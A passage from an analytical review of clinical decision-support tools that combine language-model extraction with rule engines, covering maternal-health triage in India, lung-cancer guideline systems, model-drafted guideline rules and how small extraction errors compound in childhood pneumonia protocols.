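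Noora's original tool gave a model a list of danger signs and asked it whether each message was an emergency. Noora's clinicians also consider who has the symptom, because that can change how urgent it is. A fever, for example, is an emergency in a newborn but usually not in an older child. The clinicians had never written this reasoning down, so the model had to supply its own.

The replacement, TRACE, has three steps. A model first translates the message into English, since families write in seven languages, usually in Roman script and often mixing two languages in a phrase. A model then matches the message to a vocabulary written by clinicians, which maps 745 everyday phrasings to 184 symptoms. For example, "Bleeding ho rahi hai" becomes vaginal bleeding. The model also picks out context such as the trimester or the baby's age. Finally, a rule engine applies 231 rules to the symptoms,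 the context and the patient's stored profile. Of these, 141 apply in any context, such as the rule for seizures. The other 90 require a second symptom or a particular context. Burning urination in pregnancy is an emergency only if there is also a fever, and reduced movement of the baby is an emergency only from the second trimester.

The researchers collected 769 real messages and set aside 427 for the final test, including 147 emergencies. Two of Noora's clinicians labelled every message. They agreed on 83%, and the senior clinician's view settled the rest. Recall is the share of emergencies that a tool flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The counts below follow from the published rates:

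| Design | Emergencies flagged, of 147 | Recall | False alarms, of 280 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger-sign list in the prompt | 83 | 0.565 | 44 | 0.654 |
| Structured rules in the prompt | 123 | 0.837 | 87 | 0.586 |
| TRACE | 119 | 0.810 | 73 | 0.620 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from writing the rules down. With the rules in its prompt, the model caught 40 more emergencies but also raised 43 more false alarms. When the rules were then moved into an engine, the system caught four fewer emergencies and raised 14 fewer false alarms, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The case for TRACE over the simpler design therefore rests on auditing rather than accuracy. TRACE costs about 50% more to run, but at Noora's volume that comes to only about $17 a month, excluding translation.

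TRACE missed 28 of the 147 emergencies, nearly one in five. Nurses also answer the messages it doesn't flag, so a miss may delay care rather than prevent it. But a woman who is bleeding heavily may not have time to wait while nurses answer routine questions. Some of the 28 are probably debatable, given how often the two clinicians disagreed.

Jagga and colleagues describe errors that show where such a design can fail. One pregnant woman reported a blood pressure of 167. The model correctly extracted severe hypertension, but the rule covered only women in the high-risk pregnancy programme, and Noora had listed her under general health. Another woman had completed nine months and passed the date of her operation, but the vocabulary had no entry for an overdue pregnancy. In both cases the model read the message well enough, but the written rules or vocabulary didn't cover the woman's situation,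 which is the usual weakness of a fixed protocol. A model free to use its own judgement might have caught either problem.

These gaps are at least easy to find and fix. Clinicians have added 48 rules since the launch in June 2026 without touching the prompt. Jagga and colleagues say that clinicians can do this without causing regressions (new faults in things that used to work). That is true of the extraction step, but a new rule can still cause false alarms. One existing rule flagged any prolonged bleeding after a birth and had to be narrowed. New vocabulary entries need more care because the vocabulary is part of the model's input, and a change could affect how the model extracts other symptoms.

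TRACE's results in service look better than its test results, but they are harder to interpret. In service, it has processed 152,421 messages and flagged 28,535 of them. Nurses marked 17.8% of these flags as unnecessary, whereas 38% of flags in the test were false alarms. Nurses also reported no more missed emergencies than before. But they may be overlooking errors, and Jagga and colleagues don't treat the nurses' marks as definitive because nurses work under time pressure. Messages in service also seem to be easier. TRACE flagged only 18.7% of all messages in service, compared with 26% of the non-emergencies in the test.

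Its recall in service is therefore unknown. If it were also 0.81, TRACE would have missed roughly 4,000 to 5,500 emergencies, depending on how many of its flags were correct. Even with a recall of 0.95, it would have missed about a thousand.

### A cancer guideline with and without a rule engine

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, found a clearer advantage for a rule engine, though in hospital decisions, mainly about lung cancer. In their system, MedDEx, a model reads the patient's record and fills in set fields, such as tumour size and whether surgery is complete. A rule engine works out the cancer's stage and follows the guideline to one of nine treatment situations. The model then writes a plan from the guideline text for that situation. This last step makes the output somewhat less bounded, because the rules determine the situation but not every drug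 the model names. A frontline tool could avoid this problem by displaying approved text instead.

The most useful experiment gave the model and the rule engine identical facts about each patient, including the correct stage, and asked each to choose the treatment situation. With only a list of the situations, the model matched the clinician's plan in 38.3% of cases. Adding the guideline's rules to the prompt raised this to 59.5%, compared with 79.9% for the rule engine. Further prompting didn't help, as the model scored 58.3% with step-by-step reasoning and 35.4% when nine worked examples were added as well.

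Most of the gap came from patients whose cancer had spread. The engine was right for 86.8% of them and the model, with the rules in its prompt, for 49.1%. For other patients the figures were 73.5% and 69.2%. When the cancer has spread, the rules depend on whether there is a treatable mutation, earlier treatment and the number of tumours, and the order in which these are checked matters. With step-by-step reasoning, the model found the right broad group of situations as often as the engine did (94.2%), but it often chose the wrong situation within that group.

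This may explain why the engine made so little difference in India, where most of the rules apply to a symptom regardless of context. The IMCI cough branch resembles the Indian rules more than the cancer guideline, so a model could probably follow it from a prompt fairly well. Lu and colleagues also used small models of seven or eight billion parameters. A current frontier model would probably narrow the gap, though it still couldn't guarantee the same answer every time.

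The advantage also varied between tests. On 7,458 cases drawn from 440 guidelines, MedDEx scored 96.3% for reaching the right conclusion, compared with 83.7% for the best alternative using the same model. On 7,747 multiple-choice questions it scored 69.7%, against 69.4%. The rules often left several options open on these questions, and the model had to choose between them.

A rule engine's output depends on the accuracy of the facts it receives. When MedDEx had to work out the stage from the record as well, agreement with the clinician's plan was 67.0%. When the same engine received a free-text summary and a stage that the model had predicted, agreement was 24.7%. These figures measure agreement with what clinicians had planned, and clinicians sometimes have good reasons to depart from a guideline, so not every disagreement is an error by the system.

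Bateni and Abdolali (2026), in *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, measured more directly how much extraction reduces accuracy. In their system for children with suspected appendicitis, a language model extracts the findings from notes, and a statistical program trained on past patients estimates the risk. At the first hospital, the program was right for 89.5% of children when it used the recorded values and 85.1% when it used the extracted values. At a second hospital, the figures were 81.1% and 80.7%.

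A small model still seems better suited to extracting findings than to making diagnoses. When the same model diagnosed the children by itself, it missed 21 of 86 cases of appendicitis at the first hospital, compared with two when it only extracted findings. But at the second hospital, the combined system flagged 43 of the 71 children who didn't have appendicitis. Its predictor also isn't a set of written rules, so clinicians can't approve it branch by branch as they can a protocol.

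### Models that draft the rules

Writing rules by hand is slow. Cobuccio, Faivre and Tan (2025), whose team built the software behind ePOCT+, describe converting paper guidelines as complex, expensive and error-prone. Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, attribute part of the cost to repeated exchanges between developers and busy clinicians. The result can also be very large. The copy of ePOCT+ in *CLIMB* (2026), a benchmark built partly from that algorithm, has 617 nodes and 132 diagnosis branches.

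Models can speed up the drafting. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 translate English cancer guidelines into executable rules in three steps. The model listed the medical terms, defined how they relate to one another, and then wrote the rules. It produced 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer, and all of them ran. Three clinicians compared each one with the original text and judged only about 55% of the lung cancer translations fully correct. A single-step prompt did about equally well on lung cancer (58%) but worse on pancreatic cancer.

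The model sometimes left out a detail, such as the word "urgent", or lost the order of steps, as it did with a guideline that said to scan a patient before draining the bile duct. It rarely invented anything. A tired reviewer could easily approve a rule that reads correctly but lacks one word, and in a protocol for sick children, that omission might mean a family leaves for the hospital next week instead of today.

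Most of the time may therefore go to checking rather than drafting. *Strategic Governance of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Algorithm Development* (Ahn and Kim, 2026) describes a physician who used several models to write advice for parents whose child has a seizure with a fever. The work took 245 minutes, about half of it spent comparing and checking the models' source material, and the physician stepped in 19 times. Two outside paediatricians found no serious errors. A fully automatic version took 68 minutes, but the system's own AI reviewers raised 17 issues with it, nine of them high priority. The physician had invented the method and tried it on only one topic, so the times are a rough guide at best. They also exclude approval by a national panel, which a protocol would need before health workers used it.

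Lu and colleagues had two AI coding assistants, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, write the rule code for MedDEx. The researchers checked the code against the guidelines but caution that this isn't independent clinical validation.

Some teams still use a model after people have approved the rules. In *CPGPrompt*, Deng, Martin and colleagues (2026) had a model convert guidelines for headache, back pain and prostate cancer into decision trees, which people then checked. At each branch, a model answers a yes-or-no question about the patient, such as whether the headache came on like a thunderclap, and the program saves the answer. The possible outputs are limited and the path through the tree can be traced, but nobody can review the model's answers in advance.

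The system identified every patient who needed a referral, but 288 of the 323 invented patients needed one, and a tool that referred everybody would also have identified them all. The system was much worse at finding the exact pathway. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.77 for prostate cancer, where laboratory values settle many of the questions, and 0.47 for headache, where the model had trouble with symptoms that a note ruled out.

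A fixed tree can make a model's decisions much more repeatable. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used one in *GuideTree* to review medical records for insurance claims. In five runs on the same records, their system reached the same decision 99% of the time, compared with 78% for a model given the whole record and guideline in one prompt. That is close to a guarantee, but in a clinic network with 1,000 visits a day, the remaining 1% would be about ten patients a day whose decisions could differ between runs.

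### Eight findings at 98% each

For the IMCI cough branch, a model has to extract eight findings besides the child's age: six danger signs, chest indrawing and the breathing rate. If it gets each one right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all eight right in 0.98^8, or 85%, of notes. In the other 15%, the rule engine correctly applies its rules to at least one wrong finding, and the log shows a clear path from that finding to the advice. With 30 findings, only 55% of notes would be free of errors.

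Small error rates do add up like this in practice. Bateni and Abdolali had a model turn tables of real patient data into notes, then checked about 20 facts in each of 31 notes. They found 3.4% of the facts wrong or missing. At that rate, the formula predicts that about half of the notes would be fully correct, and 14 of the 31 were. These errors came from writing the notes, but the same arithmetic applies to extracting findings.

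Not every error changes the advice, and the effect depends on the child. The table assumes that an error turns a yes into a no, or the reverse:

| Child | Errors that change the advice | Share of notes with the wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No danger signs, no indrawing, 44 breaths a minute at 18 months | A false danger sign, or a rate below 40 | 11% to 13% |
| One danger sign | The model misses it and adds no other | 1.8% |
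| Two danger signs | The model misses both and adds no other | 0.04% |

Changing 44 breaths to 46 would not harm the 18-month-old, and neither would a false report of chest indrawing where both classifications lead to five days of amoxicillin. Most of the other errors would send the child to hospital unnecessarily. The real share of these errors is probably lower than in the table, since a model is less likely to falsely report a convulsion than to miss one. The 1.8% is more serious, because it means that about one in 55 children with a single danger sign would not get an urgent referral.

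Lu and colleagues' results also show that wrong inputs often still lead to the right treatment. In English, MedDEx got the full cancer stage exactly right in only 26.9% of cases, but it chose the right treatment situation in 67.0%, because several stages lead to the same treatment. When the researchers removed the program that calculates the stage, staging accuracy fell by 18.8 percentage points, but agreement on the final plan fell by only 1.3 points.

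The assumption that errors are independent is unrealistic, because a badly translated or confused note will tend to produce several at once. For the same average error rate, more than 85% of notes would then be fully correct, but the rest would contain more errors each. A child with two danger signs would have much less protection than the table shows, because the model could miss both signs for the same reason.

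Findings missing from the note are a separate problem. Gupta and colleagues generated rules that treat any unrecorded finding as absent, and they warn that this is unsafe when records are incomplete. In their test on 20 patient descriptions based on real cases, most of the wrong recommendations came from missing or extra facts about the patient, not from bad rules. A safer form would mark each finding as yes, no or not recorded.

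But the third value means the software has to ask questions again. The sample note about the 18-month-old doesn't mention vomiting, lethargy, stridor or blood oxygen, so the software would have to ask about those four of the eight findings. IDinsight's *From Guidelines to Guidance* describes a tool along these lines for the version of IMCI that includes newborns. The tool stores the guideline as rules and uses a model to work out the next question to ask. IDinsight gives no results from patients.

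Automatic checks can catch some errors without troubling the worker. Bateni and Abdolali's program rejects impossible values, such as a temperature of 50°C, and can send them back to the clinician. But it would accept a breathing rate of 38 a minute even if the note had 44, because 38 is plausible.

Catching plausible errors requires a person, so the app could show the worker the eight extracted findings and ask them to confirm each one. If the worker caught half of the errors, the share of fully correct forms would rise from 85% to 92%. At 20 seconds per patient, a nurse who sees 70 patients a day would spend 23 minutes on this check, and a nurse that busy may well tap "confirm" without reading.

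Asking the worker to confirm only the findings that affect the advice would probably save very little work. A computer can identify these findings by changing each one in turn and rerunning the rules. For the 18-month-old, a change to any of the six danger signs or a large enough change to the breathing rate would alter the advice, so the worker would have to confirm seven of the eight findings. Children without danger signs, like this one, probably make up most of the patients with a cough.

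The app could also require the worker to enter a measured breathing rate before continuing. That removes the extraction error but brings back the mandatory field and the temptation to make up a number, as some ePOCT+ users seem to have done.

It may be better not to rely on extraction for the few findings that most affect the decision. The worker could tap the danger signs and enter the breathing rate, while the model reads the rest of the note and raises concerns that the rules don't cover, such as the groundnuts. The worker would have to enter nearly as much data for a coughing child as before, but the most important guarantees would cover every step from those entries to the referral or amoxicillin.

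### Tests on patients

No published trial seems to have measured patients' recovery when a model extracts the findings and a rule engine decides. Jagga and colleagues have no outcome data for TRACE. Noora plans a randomised trial of its whole WhatsApp chatbot, so the trial would not separate the effect of the rule engine from that of the rest of the service.

The AI Consult trial by Agweyu and colleagues provides the closest outcome evidence, if a prompt that contains guidelines counts as a combined design. The trial found no significant difference in treatment failure. But this is the loosest of the combinations because the model still writes the advice, so the result provides little evidence about a tool in which rules make the decision.

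Another Kenyan tool, AIFYA, uses a human-supervised language model aligned with the national protocols for newborn care. In *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, Kuria, Kamau and colleagues (2026) describe their early-stage evaluation of the tool in routine use at two public health facilities. Two facilities are far too few to show whether the tool prevents deaths.

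ePOCT+, a fixed protocol, greatly reduced antibiotic prescribing in Tanzania and Rwanda. This evidence partly applies to a combined tool whose rules a model drafted and clinicians approved, because health workers would use it in the same way. It applies much less to a tool that extracts findings from notes, even if its rules are identical to those of ePOCT+. The questions in ePOCT+ prompt workers to examine the child, and workers who used it checked more symptoms and signs. A worker who only writes a note gets no such prompt, and the model can't extract signs that nobody checked for, such as chest indrawing.

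A trial could test this by giving two groups of clinics the same rules. Health workers in one group would answer set questions, while those in the other would write notes for a model to read. Observers would record what the workers in each group examine.
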